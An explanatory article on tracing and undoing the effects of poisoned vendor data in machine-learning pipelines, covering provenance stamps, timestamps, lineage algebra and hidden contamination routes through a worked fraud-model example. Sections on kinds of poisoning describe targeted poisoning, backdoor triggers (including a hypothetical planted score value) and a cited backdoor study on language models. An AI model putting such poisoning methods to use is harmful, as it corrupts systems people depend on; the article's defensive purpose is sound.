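# Tracing and Rolling Back Poisoned Vendor Data in Machine-Learning Pipelines

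## How a vendor's data reaches a model and what a poisoned feed does

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data so that the model makes errors. Few companies gather all of that data themselves. Lenders buy credit scores, insurers buy property records, and online shops pay for lookups that estimate where a customer's device is and whether it has a history of fraud. A feed is data that an outside vendor delivers repeatedly, as files, a stream or answers to queries. Some feeds are very large. Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus in the United States, delivered more than 2.8 billion consumer files to US lenders in 2021, according to a letter from lawmakers published by Senator Warren's office (2022). When a feed is found to have carried false values, the buyer must find the datasets, models and decisions that those values reached and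 then undo the damage as far as possible. How hard this is depends largely on the route the data took.

### From delivery to prediction

Ingestion software first fetches the vendor's file or receives its stream, then stores the data. Cleaning programs remove duplicates, convert units and fill in missing values. Next, the buyer joins the vendor's data to its own records by matching on a key, such as a customer number or an address. The buyer then computes features, the quantities that a model takes as input. Some features are the vendor's values unchanged, while others combine sources. For example, a shop might compute the distance between the billing address in its records and the location a vendor reports for the customer's device. A feature vector is the list of values, often from several sources, that describes one case to a model.

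A training set is a table of feature vectors for past cases, each with a label that records how the case turned out. Labels may also come from outside. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of security companies that download labelled malware data from the vendor VirusTotal. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit the labels. Once the model is in use, the pipeline fetches current values for each new case from the same vendors and builds a feature vector by the same steps, which the model uses to make a prediction. Many buyers keep that vector and add it to a later training set when the outcome is known.

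Nothing on this route alerts the buyer when a vendor's data changes. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a vendor may alter its cleaning procedures, or a source system may give a field a new meaning, without any version change on the buyer's side. The altered data then flows into every later dataset unless the ingestion software recorded the state of the source at the time. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what anyone did to it afterwards. A snapshot is an unchangeable copy of a dataset at a given time, which lets the buyer identify exactly which data a training run used, even after the feed changes. A buyer needs both, because with only a snapshot it can reproduce last March's table but still not know which values came from which vendor. Linked provenance records form a lineage graph, which connects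 sources, datasets, models and outputs by the steps that produced one from another. Cesarano and Monperrus judge that current software records this graph only partially.

### Bad values in training and bad values in use

False values do harm both in training and at prediction time. In a training set, they change the model itself, because training fits the parameters to whatever the rows contain. The resulting errors last as long as the model stays in use, and they can affect cases in which every live value is correct. False values at prediction time leave the model unchanged but give it a wrong description of the case, so even a sound model returns an answer that fits the wrong description. These errors stop when the feed recovers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), also distinguishes the training stage from the deployment stage, and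 uses "poisoning" only for the training stage. A vendor's feed usually supplies both stages, so a single incident tends to cause both harms.

Equifax's own problem in 2022 occurred mostly at prediction time. Equifax (2022) explained that a coding fault on a server produced wrong credit scores from 17 March to 6 April, although the credit reports behind the scores stayed correct. The extent of the harm is disputed. On 31 May, almost eight weeks after the fix, Inman (2022), a property news site, relayed a trade report that the fault had affected about 12% of the scores calculated in the period. Fortune (2022) cited a Wall Street Journal account of wrong scores for millions of people. Equifax replied that fewer than 300,000 consumers saw a shift of 25 points or more, and that only a small number of people may have received a different credit decision. The lawmakers wrote of higher interest rates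 and denied applications. These figures do not all conflict, because some count wrong scores and others count large shifts, and neither count shows how many credit decisions changed. Equifax sent lenders corrected scores, and sent updated data to those that had calculated their own scores from its data. This corrected the input for lenders whose rules or models were sound, but it could not by itself reopen loan applications they had already refused.

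Unity, a video game software company, experienced the training-time harm the same spring. Its Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to help determine, when an ad is requested, which bids are likely to perform best. AdExchanger, a trade publication, reported that the tool's performance suffered after the company took in what its chief executive, John Riccitiello, called "bad data from a large customer". The data came from a customer rather than a vendor, but it was still outside data that went into training. Unity put the loss at roughly $110 million for 2022, a figure that covers both the bad data and a fault in Unity's own platform, according to the earnings call transcript on Equibles (2022). The transcript also says that Unity had to rebuild the data, then train and improve the models, before it could expect the revenue to return. AdExchanger later listed the episode among the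 reasons for rebuilding the tool from scratch.

Each harm can also lead to the other. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes an outage at Google involving a model that was trained every day on the previous day's queries. An upstream call to fetch data began to fail in some cases and returned the error code −1 instead of the real value. Because −1 was also a valid value for that feature, everything looked normal. The live data was then used for training, which carried the error into the model. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019), the work behind this account, warns that errors in input data can cancel any gain from better algorithms.

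In some recent systems, training and use are hard to separate. A tabular foundation model first gets general training, mostly on synthetic tables, and then makes each prediction by reading a set of labelled rows without training on them. Alparslan (2026) observes in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* that if those rows come from a live table, a false row takes effect at the next prediction, and whoever wrote it can delete it afterwards. The more often an owner retrains an ordinary model, the sooner a false row can affect its predictions too.

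### Kinds of poisoning

The crudest attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse on all cases until it is useless. Cinà and colleagues illustrate it with a model that classifies pictures of dogs and parrots. The attacker swaps the labels on some of the training pictures, which shifts the model's boundary between the two animals and makes it more likely to misclassify any later picture. Swapping labels may require changing a large share of the data, and the damage is hard to hide because ordinary performance measures, such as precision and recall, usually reveal it.

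Targeted poisoning spoils only a few chosen predictions, so overall accuracy is little or no help in detecting it. The amount of bad data can be very small. Alparslan tested this on 30 public datasets, using at most 2,400 training rows. The attack replaced one row with an exact copy of the targeted case, but with the wrong label. When a model had originally predicted the target correctly, this single row reversed the prediction 98.7% of the time for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), 52% for CatBoost, which builds its trees one after another, and 1.8% for logistic regression. The same copy with the right label never reversed a correct prediction. For two tabular foundation models, the wrong label reversed 53% and 65%, while a standard accuracy measure on all other cases moved by no more than 0.001 on average. The attacker in this test had unusual advantages, knowing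 the target's exact features and choosing the label, and the models ran at their default settings. Even so, the share of bad rows is evidently a poor guide to the harm. An attacker can also target a whole group of cases that share some features, which NIST calls subpopulation poisoning.

A backdoor is a behaviour planted through training data that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In a standard example retold by Cinà and colleagues, the attacker puts a yellow sticker on some training pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained model then reads clean signs correctly but mistakes any stop sign with a yellow sticker for a speed limit. Language models are vulnerable to the same attack. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, cites a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which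 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviours in models, urges organisations to vet their data sources and track provenance continuously. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the live inputs, since someone has to supply the trigger later. An intruder inside a vendor's feed may well control both.

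Neither Equifax nor Google described an attacker, and Unity spoke only of bad data. Accidental corruption still calls for much the same response as tampering, because a model's parameters depend on the values in the rows, not on how those values became wrong. In either case, the buyer has to find out which rows are bad, what they reached, and what to replace them with. Intent matters more when searching for the bad rows. An accident often leaves a regular pattern, such as a run of −1s or a fault confined to one server, whereas an attacker picks values that look ordinary and may falsify the vendor's account of what happened. A buyer who does not yet know the cause is safer assuming tampering.

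### A shop with three vendors

As an example, an imaginary online shop scores 100,000 orders a month for fraud. Vendor A supplies location features, vendor B a device-risk score (an estimate of how likely it is that the customer's phone or computer belongs to a fraudster), and vendor C an index of fraud by region. B's score is available for 60% of orders, so 60,000 feature vectors a month contain one. On the first of each month, the shop trains a new model on the previous 12 months of orders, or 1.2 million rows, each with 40 features and a label of honest or fraudulent. The labels are assumed to be complete by the end of each month, though in practice customers may dispute a charge weeks later.

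On 10 June, B reports that someone tampered with its scores from 1 March to 20 April. The period in which a feed delivered bad data is its contamination window. Here it covers 60,000 scored orders from March and, if orders arrive evenly, 40,000 from April, which makes 100,000 bad rows. They make up about 8.3% of the rows in the June training set and nearly 14% of the rows that have a device-risk score. The 100,000 bad scores are only about 0.2% of the set's 48 million individual values. The last clean model is the one from 1 March, whose training rows end with February.

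The shop suffered both harms. Throughout March it ran a clean model on false scores. By late May the scores were genuine again, but the model had been trained partly on false ones. It might even have performed better on tampered scores than on true ones, if the tampering was consistent enough for training to adapt to it. If nobody removed the bad rows, the last of them would not drop out of the 12-month training set until the model of 1 May the following year.

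B may not know what the intruder wanted. Random scores would train the model to give device risk less weight, a mild form of general degradation. Low scores for one make of phone, written on orders that were probably honest, could train the model to treat that phone as low risk. To create a backdoor, the intruder might put one odd value, say 0.1737, on thousands of probably honest orders, and later arrange for fraudulent orders to arrive with the same value. In all of these cases the intruder can't change the labels, because the shop assigns them itself. NIST notes that backdoor attacks under this restriction typically need more poisoned rows, but 100,000 rows is plenty.

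The shop now needs a rollback, which means returning a system to a state free of the bad data's influence, by any method. There are four views on how to prepare for one and carry it out. The first is that the shop should record the source of every input, so that it can look up each row, model and decision that B's scores affected. The second is that it should test its data and models for signs of poisoning, without waiting for B to report a problem. The third is that it should restore the last clean model from storage or retrain without the bad rows. The fourth is that it should adjust the trained model's parameters until the model behaves as if it had never learned from those rows.

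## Stamping feature vectors with their source

On 10 June the shop learns which vendor delivered false data and when. The argument for the first view is that if every value in the shop's tables records its vendor and delivery time, a single database query can find the contamination. A provenance stamp is a set of identifiers on a row or value that gives its vendor, delivery batch, version and time of arrival. With stamps, the shop can query the June training set for every row whose device-risk score came from B between 1 March and 20 April and get back the 100,000 bad rows.

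The query works even when the false scores look ordinary. A statistical test may miss values an intruder chose carefully and may flag legitimate ones. In *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, Stokes, England and Kane (2021) point to both kinds of error in existing detectors and propose provenance records and file fingerprints as an alternative.

Stamps also show which data the shop can keep. Without them, the shop might have to discard all of the roughly 166,700 orders from between 1 March and 20 April. The stamps show that about 66,700 of those orders never had a score from B. In the other 100,000 rows, 39 of the 40 features are sound.

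Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case in which nobody had such records. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the collection where feasible. But no software connected the collection to the models built from it, so nobody could automate the search for those models. An owner needs a record made at the time of training, because retraining a model and comparing the results can't show which data it was trained on. Two runs of the same procedure usually give different parameters.

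However, stamps help only after someone discovers that a batch is bad, and B did not report the problem until seven weeks after the tampering ended.

### The fields of a stamp

Cesarano and Monperrus say that ingestion software should record the time of acquisition, the source and the schema version, and note that gaps in these details limit how far back anyone can trace a dataset. A stamp for rollback needs a few more details. The table shows the stamp for a score that B returned on 3 April. Because B answers queries one at a time, the shop treats each day's answers as a batch.

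| Field | Example | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | B | Limits the search to one supplier |
| Batch | B's answers for 3 April | Picks out deliveries in the contamination window |
| Content hash | Fingerprint of that day's stored answers | Reveals whether the stored copy has changed |
| Schema version | 3 (scores run from 0 to 1) | Separates a false value from a change of scale |
| Transformation code version | 58 | Separates the vendor's errors from the shop's own |
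| Event time | 3 April, 14:05:00 | Fixes the moment that the score describes |
| Arrival time | 3 April, 14:05:01 | Fixes the moment when the shop could first use it |

A content hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes if even one character does. Stokes and colleagues hash small files whole and divide large ones into fixed-length chunks, each with its own hash. If someone alters a value in a stored large file, only the hash of its chunk changes, which shows roughly where to look. Inserting a row shifts everything after it, so the hashes of later chunks change too. A hash that the shop computes on arrival can't reveal earlier tampering. B's false scores would match their hashes, so proving that a delivery is genuine requires a signature or some other evidence from the vendor.

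The code version matters because a wrong feature may come from an error in the buyer's own code. *Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (Li, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2023) describes a Microsoft design in which each version of a set of features has its own fixed transformation code, so changing the code means creating a new version. The same rule should cover features that another model computes. *EventGPT* (2026) presents a model that condenses a bank customer's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other models to use. Embeddings from different versions of the model are not comparable, so each version needs a separate set of features. If the bank rolled back the model, it would have to recompute every embedding from the withdrawn version.

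### Why a stamp needs two times

Suppose B repairs its records and sends the shop a file of corrected scores on 12 June. The shop now holds two records for an order placed on 3 April.

| Event time | Arrival time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 3 April | 0.12 |
| 3 April | 12 June | 0.81 |

If the shop records only event times, the original score and its correction look like duplicates. The cleaning program would probably keep only one, and if it kept the correction, the shop would lose the evidence of what its model had used. If the shop records only arrival times, the correction looks like a score for 12 June, and the shop can't match it to the order. Database researchers call the event time "valid time" and the arrival time "transaction time."

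The dates in B's notice, 1 March to 20 April, could be event times or arrival times. If the intruder altered answers as they left B's servers, the bad scores are those that arrived in that period, including a late score for 28 February that arrived on 2 March. If the intruder altered B's stored device histories for those dates, the bad scores are those with event times in that period, and the late score is sound. The shop has to ask B which it means, and can act on the answer only if it recorded both times.

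Vendors restate old data even when no incident prompts it. Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, downloaded British electricity data from a commercial vendor on 1 June 2026 and downloaded the same period again on 7 October. Wind generation figures for each of the last 32 days before the first download had changed, by a median of 0.9% among the values that differed. Solar figures for 13 days in May had changed, by a median of 4.4%. None of the more than 60,000 auction prices had changed. The vendor did not keep the earlier generation figures, so a buyer who wants to consult them later needs its own copy.

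A feature store, a system that keeps computed features for many models, uses both times. It usually has two halves, which *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) describes as an offline store for building training sets and an online store that live models read. To build a training set, the offline store matches each past case with the feature values that held at that moment. This operation, called a point-in-time join, is mainly meant to prevent leakage, which occurs when training data includes information that was unavailable when the prediction was made. A model trained with leakage scores well in tests but performs worse in use.

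For rollback it helps to write the join with an explicit cut-off. Take an order at time *t* and a cut-off *c*. Among the records with event time ≤ *t* and arrival time ≤ *c*, the join picks the one with the latest event time, and if several share that event time, the one that arrived last. The choice of *c* depends on what the shop wants to know about the order of 3 April:

- With *c* = *t*, the join returns 0.12, the score that the live model used.
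- With *c* = 1 May, it again returns 0.12, the score that went into the May training set.
- With *c* set to any date after 12 June, it returns 0.81, the score that belongs in a repaired training set.

Feast, a widely used open-source feature store, offers the first and last of these. According to Feast's *Point-in-time joins*, the software by default restricts only the event time and uses the creation time to choose between records for the same moment, so it can return a value that someone corrected long after the case. A team that rebuilds its spring training set in July therefore gets the corrected scores, which is convenient for a repair but misleading for anyone trying to find out what the old model learned from. An optional setting excludes any value created after the case, although some storage systems do not support it yet. Neither setting provides the second choice, a cut-off at the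 date of an old training run, so the shop would need its own query or a snapshot.

Creation time is also not quite the same as arrival time. In Microsoft's design, creation time is when the feature store computed and saved the record. If the shop recomputes its April features in July from B's uncorrected answers, they will have a July creation time and still be false, so the arrival time has to come from the original delivery. The design also keeps every version of a record in the offline store but only the latest in the online store, so the online store can't show what it supplied to a model in April. Li and colleagues say they had not yet built some parts of the design.

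Timestamps also cause errors. Alfalah examined the common rule of choosing the latest weather-based forecast issued before an auction closes. A forecast's issue time is the start of the weather model's run, hours before the vendor publishes the result. For one weather model, the rule picked a forecast that was still unpublished on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days. The difference arose because the auction followed British clock time, so its deadline came an hour earlier relative to the forecasts in summer. A test using only winter data would have found almost no errors. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) argues that such mistakes are easy to find, because checking for them means comparing timestamps and requires no training.

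### Where-, why- and how-provenance

Stamping a delivered value with its source is straightforward, but it is harder to decide what stamp belongs on a row that a query has built from several others. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished where-provenance, the location from which the query copied a value, from why-provenance, the source data that influenced whether the row appeared. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added a record of how the source rows combined and suggested calling it how-provenance.

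Their method writes the record as a polynomial. Suppose the shop sends an order for manual review if B lists the device as suspicious or C lists the region as suspicious. Every row gets a letter for its batch: *a* for the shop's orders, *b* for B's list and *c* for C's list. When the query joins two rows, the method multiplies their letters because the result needs both rows. When the query can reach the same result in two ways, the method adds the terms for each way. An order that both vendors flag has the provenance *a·b + a·c*, while an order that only B flags has *a·b*.

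In this algebra, zero means that a row is not in the table. To withdraw B's list, the shop sets *b* to zero:

- *a·b + a·c* becomes *a*·0 + *a·c* = *a·c*. The order stays under review because of C's list.
- *a·b* becomes *a*·0 = 0. The order drops off the review list.

Green and colleagues proved that this shortcut, running the query once with letters and substituting values later, gives the same result as substituting values before running the query. The shop can therefore use the stored polynomials to work out which rows survive, without rerunning the query on cleaned data. The same three researchers list this use in their slides under "deletion propagation".

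A plain list of contributing batches would be less useful. It would read {*a*, *b*, *c*} for the first order and {*a*, *b*} for the second, and since both contain *b*, the shop would have reason to doubt both. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, call such a list lineage. They use "why-provenance" for something more informative, a set of witnesses, where each witness is a group of rows that suffices to produce the result. The first order's witnesses are {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}, which is already enough to see that it survives. (Green and colleagues use "why-provenance" for the plain list, which is partly why they find it inadequate.)

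The polynomial can also be used to count results. If a feature is the number of alerts on an order, setting every letter in *a·b + a·c* to 1 gives 2 alerts, and then setting *b* to 0 gives 1. A set of witnesses can't always be used to count, because it doesn't record when the same rows produce a result more than once.

One weakness of using where-provenance for stamps is that two queries with identical results can copy a value from different places, as Cheney and colleagues show. In their example, a travel website joins a table of agencies to a table of tours by the agency's name. The query can take the name from either table, and the name's where-provenance changes accordingly. Similarly, a region code that appears in both the shop's records and C's file would get the stamp of whichever source the programmer happened to select.

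The theory fits the shop's review list better than its training set. The algebra covers selecting, joining and merging rows, but it has no subtraction. It can't handle a rule that approves every order whose device is absent from B's list, because deleting B's rows would add orders to the result. Averages need a further extension. In the training set, the shop keeps orders that have no score from B and leaves the field blank. Setting *b* to zero in a simple product would delete the whole row, whereas the shop only wants to blank one value, so recording where-provenance for each value is more practical.

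Software can compute these records automatically. ProvSQL, an add-on for the PostgreSQL database documented in the extension directory PGXN, has one function that returns a result's witnesses and another that returns its polynomial. Cheney and colleagues distinguish two strategies. An eager system carries annotations along as each query runs, which takes time and storage. A lazy system works backwards from the output, the query and the source data, but only when someone asks where a result came from. The lazy approach uses fewer resources day to day but fails if the source data is gone. Vendors readily overwrite old values, so a buyer of feeds should be wary of this approach unless it keeps its own copies.

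### Stamping values, rows or batches

The June training set holds 48 million values. A 16-byte identifier on each would take 768 MB, twice the 384 MB that the values themselves take if each is an 8-byte number. Alternatively, each row can carry three 4-byte batch numbers, one per vendor, which takes 14.4 MB for 1.2 million rows. Each number points to a separate table that stores the full stamp once per batch. Keeping only that table takes the least space. Three batches a day for a year make about 1,100 stamps, or roughly 220 kB at 200 bytes each.

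| Scheme | Space, uncompressed | What a search for bad batches finds |
|---|---|---|
| One identifier per value | 768 MB | The individual bad values |
| Three batch numbers per row | 14.4 MB | The affected rows, and which vendor's features to distrust in them |
| One stamp per batch | About 0.2 MB | The datasets built from a bad batch, but not the rows |

At the shop's scale, even the scheme that uses the most storage fits on a memory stick. The difference matters more for a large lender or advertising company. With a billion rows and a thousand features, identifiers on every value would take 16 TB, while three batch numbers per row would take 12 GB. Compression narrows the gap because neighbouring values often share a batch.

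The row scheme works as long as all of a vendor's values in a row come from one batch. It fails when a lookup times out and the pipeline substitutes yesterday's value for one feature but not for the others. It also fails for features computed over several days. If the shop computed a device's highest score over 30 days, the feature would draw on up to 30 of B's batches, and a single batch number could not identify them all. An identifier on each value works for such a feature only if it points to a list of batches.

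A row's batch number also doesn't show whether a value came from the vendor or from the cleaning program that fills gaps. The shop can record this by adding one bit per feature, set to 1 if the program filled in the value. For 40 features, this takes 5 bytes per row, or 6 MB for the whole training set.

Batch numbers can't separate good records from bad ones within the same batch. Equifax traced its wrong scores to a fault on one server. A lender that received scores from several servers in one delivery would have needed the server's name on each record. Per-value identifiers solve this problem only if the vendor supplies that detail.

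### What existing tools record

No common tool covers the whole job. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a vocabulary for describing entities such as files, activities such as cleaning jobs, agents such as vendors, and the relations between them, such as an activity using one file and generating another. PROV doesn't collect this information, so other software has to supply it. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies, including two on systems that store their records as PROV graphs. An auditor can query such a graph to find where a dataset came from, how it was anonymised and who approved the model.

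OpenLineage does some of that collecting. It is a standard format for messages that data-processing jobs send as they run. Each message identifies the job, the run, and the datasets it read and wrote, and can list which input columns went into each output column. For the shop, these messages would show that the June training job read a table containing B's scores, but not which rows had scores from March.

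Other tools preserve the data. DVC (Data Version Control) keeps a hash of each data file in Git, the system programmers use to store versions of their code, and puts the data in separate storage. lakeFS adds Git-like commits and branches to an entire store of files. Cesarano and Monperrus note that both produce snapshots of whole datasets. Delta Lake and Apache Iceberg create a new snapshot of an individual table each time it changes, so a query can read the table as it was at an earlier version or time.

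These snapshots last only as long as the owner keeps the old files. By default, Delta Lake's clean-up command deletes files that a table stopped using more than seven days ago. The shop heard about the tampering 101 days after it began. If the shop ran the clean-up every week with that setting, the March versions of its tables would be gone.

Recent versions of Delta Lake and Iceberg can also give each row a permanent identifier and record the table version in which it last changed. This doesn't show which of B's deliveries a row came from, so the shop's ingestion code has to write the batch numbers into ordinary columns, and every later program has to copy them.

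It is unclear how many companies do all this, but the available evidence suggests that adoption is low. Nirujan and colleagues cite an analysis of 53,925 open-source projects in which developers had adopted simple experiment trackers far more often than tools for organising whole workflows. They attribute this to developers' resistance to anything that requires restructuring a pipeline. Carrying stamps from ingestion through to training requires such restructuring.

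### Where stamps get lost

Buneman, Khanna and Tan said in their 2001 talk *Data Provenance* that provenance typically disappears when people copy, transcribe or transform databases. The same operations cause most of the provenance loss in a modern pipeline.

Joins often drop the record of where a value came from. A programmer who lists the columns a model needs will often leave out the batch number, because the model doesn't use it. When a cleaning program removes duplicates, it may keep A's copy of a region code and delete C's identical one, along with the evidence that C had supplied it. A misconfigured join can also drop the values themselves. Microsoft's *Point-in-time support using time series feature tables* warns that if a team doesn't declare which column holds the time, the software matches only rows with exactly the same time. Most orders would then have no matching score, and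 another program might fill in the missing values.

Imputation, or filling gaps, creates values that no vendor delivered. The simplest method copies the last known score forward, often under the new date and without the old batch number. Another fills every blank with the median of the other scores, so the new value depends on all of them. If the shop had used the median, about 66,700 orders in the contamination window would contain a number computed partly from B's false scores, and a search for B's batches would miss them all.

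Exports break the chain more completely. An analyst saves a table as a spreadsheet without the stamp columns, works on it for a week and loads it back. The ingestion software then stamps it with a new arrival time and an internal source. Files that people make by hand are worse because they may never have had a stamp. If an analyst looked through B's scores in April and typed up a list of trusted phone models, that list could carry the intruder's influence for years under the analyst's name. Written notes on where such a file came from help a little, though Nirujan and colleagues observe that hand-made documentation soon goes out of date as data and code change.

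The shop can limit these losses by making its training job reject any vendor value that lacks a batch number. If that is too strict, it can count the values that lack one. In the June training set, 720,000 rows have a device-risk score. If 2% of these scores lacked a batch number, the shop would have 14,400 scores of unknown date, and about 2,000 of them would be false if the missing numbers were spread evenly. It would have to discard all 14,400 or knowingly train on the false ones, and a targeted attack may need only one row.

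## Tracing a contaminated feed to datasets, models and decisions

A forward trace starts from a bad input and searches for everything derived from it. A backward trace looks for the inputs responsible for a bad output, which helps more when no vendor has reported a problem. B's notice of 10 June gives the shop the starting point for a forward trace. If the stamps are complete, the trace begins with a few database queries.

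### From the vendor's notice to a list of decisions

The shop first determines the contamination window. Suppose B confirms that its dates, 1 March to 20 April, are arrival times. The shop looks up those dates in its table of batches and gets 51 batch numbers, one for each day. It then searches its stored feature vectors for those numbers and finds the 100,000 bad rows.

The next step is to find the training sets that contained those rows. It is safer to search the snapshot that each training run used than to rely on order dates, which are nearly enough but don't show which rows the cleaning programs removed. The 1 April snapshot contains 60,000 bad rows, and the 1 May and 1 June snapshots each contain all 100,000. The training job records then show which model was trained on each snapshot.

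To trace the effects from models to decisions, the shop needs a log that records the feature vector and model version for every order. A decision is affected if its feature vector contained a false score or if the model that made it was trained on any false scores.

| Orders placed | Model in use | Bad rows in its training set | Affected decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 March | 0 | 60,000 |
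| April | 1 April | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| May | 1 May | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1–10 June | 1 June | 100,000 | About 33,000 |

About 293,000 decisions were affected. The model was clean in March, so only orders with a score from B count for that month. From 1 April all orders count, about 233,000, because the bad rows had changed the parameters the model applies to everyone. In 40,000 of the April decisions, the model also received a false score.

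Few tools cover the whole path. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) presents a low-overhead way to follow individual values through data preparation. The software records which input rows became which output rows, describes what each step does to the columns, and combines the two to work out a value's history. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) also follows data through preparation, but its software doesn't link predictions to training data. For the last part of the path, Cesarano and Monperrus want serving software to tag every response with the versions of the components that produced it, and say that no mainstream serving software does so.

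An affected decision may still have been correct. For March orders, the shop can rerun the old model on B's corrected scores to see which decisions change. For later orders, it first needs a clean replacement model. Far fewer decisions may change than were affected. In the Equifax incident, a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau consent order (CFPB, 2025) reports that more than 600,000 consumers' scores fell by at least 10 points, but says only that "thousands" may have received worse credit terms.

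### Dating the start

All of these counts depend on the tampering's start date, 1 March. If it had begun one day earlier, about 2,100 bad rows would have entered the training set of the 1 March model. That model would no longer be clean, so the shop could not restore it as hoped and would have to add the 40,000 March orders without a score from B to the list. With the 2,100 orders from 28 February, that makes about 42,000 more decisions. A one-day error in the end date matters far less. If the tampering had lasted until 21 April, the shop would have 2,000 more bad rows but no more affected decisions, because every April decision is already on the list.

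Even a vendor's own coding fault can be hard to date. Equifax says its fault produced wrong credit scores from 17 March to 6 April 2022. A trade report relayed by Inman put the start at 16 March, and the CFPB says the fault persisted until 8 April. A lender that relied on Equifax's dates would not have checked the scores it bought on 7 April.

A second fault at Equifax shows a much larger error. According to the CFPB, a coding mistake in March 2022 duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 consumer files. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but was still removing duplicates in November, and it found 10,000 more dating back to at least January 2020. Three of its systems had been sending other duplicates, so the older ones may have had a different cause. The cause would make no difference to anyone who had trained a model on the files, because the data had been wrong for more than two years before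 the March 2022 mistake.

Tampering by an intruder is even harder to date, because the intruder may try out the attack on a few records first and then delete the logs. The earliest false score found proves only that the tampering had started by then. The shop can estimate the start more closely if B still has sound device histories and recomputes its scores for January and February as well. The shop would compare the recomputed scores with the answers it stored at the time and look for the first day on which they differ by more than routine revisions explain.

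If the vendor gives no notice, there may be several possible causes. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system whose answers get worse after three components change separately within two weeks. By the time enough users have complained, the range of possible dates has widened. An early start costs the shop much more than a late end, so it should treat February's scores as suspect until B produces evidence that they are sound.

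### Routes that a search for bad rows misses

A search by batch number finds every row that contains one of B's false scores, but those scores can also influence rows and models that don't contain them.

Bad rows can affect clean ones through constants that the pipeline computes from the whole training set. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021) divides every row by the largest norm (feature-vector length) in the dataset, so one absurd value could shrink all the other rows almost to zero. Averages move less. If true device-risk scores average 0.30 and the false ones average 0.05, the average over the 720,000 scored rows in the June training set drops to about 0.265. A pipeline that centres the scores subtracts this average from each one. The small shift probably does little harm, because it is the same in training and in use. But if the shop deletes the bad rows and keeps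 the old constant, it hasn't achieved exact removal, which means producing a model by a procedure that never used the removed data.

Category averages can do more damage. Suppose the shop describes each make of phone by the average device-risk score of its past orders. One make has 5,000 scored orders with a true average of 0.50, and the intruder gave 500 of them a score of 0.05. The average falls to 0.455. This value goes into every row for that make, including rows from the previous summer and rows that never had a score from B, but a search by batch number would find only the 500 altered orders.

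Embeddings behave the same way if the network that computes them was trained on bad rows. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), a study of deleting training data from image classifiers, avoids the problem by using features designed before any data is seen. Features built from the training images, such as cluster centres, need a separate deletion rule. If the features come from a network pretrained on other data, the guarantee covers only the data used afterwards.

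Bad rows can also keep good ones out of the training set. In *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation*, Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla (2026) examine a common kind of cleaning rule, in which an earlier record blocks later ones that resemble it. They tested the rule on 1,001 records from the AskUbuntu forum at 51 similarity cutoffs. At 13 of the cutoffs, deleting a record that the rule had excluded let another record in. In the shop's case, an order with a false score might have displaced a similar order with a true score, and nothing in the training set would show that the second order had existed.

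*Forgetting by Rewriting* identifies selection and self-training as the hard part of deletion. In self-training, a model labels new cases and then learns from its own labels. The shop does something similar if it labels every order it refuses as fraudulent, since a refused order has no payment to dispute. If it refuses 2% of orders, the April and May models assigned 4,000 of the labels in the June training set. About 3,200 of those labels are on rows without a false score from B, so a search for rows with false scores would miss them.

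Leaving refused orders out of training doesn't solve this, because the contaminated model's refusals still determine which orders the next model can learn from. If it wrongly refuses all orders from one make of phone, the shop collects no legitimate orders from that make to correct the mistake. The same can happen wherever a company feeds logs of live predictions back into training, which Cesarano and Monperrus describe as a normal part of AI systems.

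Models can also pick up faults from other models. The shop trains from scratch every month, but many companies use a warm start, in which training begins with the previous model's parameters. Every later model would then descend from the 1 April model, whatever rows it was trained on. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can pick up the teacher's faults without being trained on any of B's data, sometimes from outputs that look harmless.

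Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*, represent inheritance between models as a graph with an edge from each model to those made from it. A breadth-first search marks the models trained on the data in question, then the models made from those, and so on until it finds no more. If a model inherits from two contaminated ancestors, a repair has to deal with both.

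Contaminated data can also affect a model through the tests used to choose it. Suppose that before training the final model of 1 April, the shop trains trial versions on earlier months, compares them on March's orders and keeps the best settings. False scores appear in only 5% of the final training set but in 60% of March's orders. Deleting the bad rows and retraining with the same settings would not remove the false scores' influence on the choice of settings. *Tribuo* (2021) describes a Java machine-learning library that makes this influence traceable by storing the provenance of both the model and its test data in each evaluation.

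The shop can follow these routes only if its software keeps the right records from the start:

| Route | What to record |
|---|---|
| Scaling constants and category averages | Each computed value as a separate item in the lineage graph, with the snapshot behind it |
| Embeddings | The version of the network that made each one, and that network's training snapshot |
| Removed duplicates | The rows that the cleaning program dropped, and the row that blocked each |
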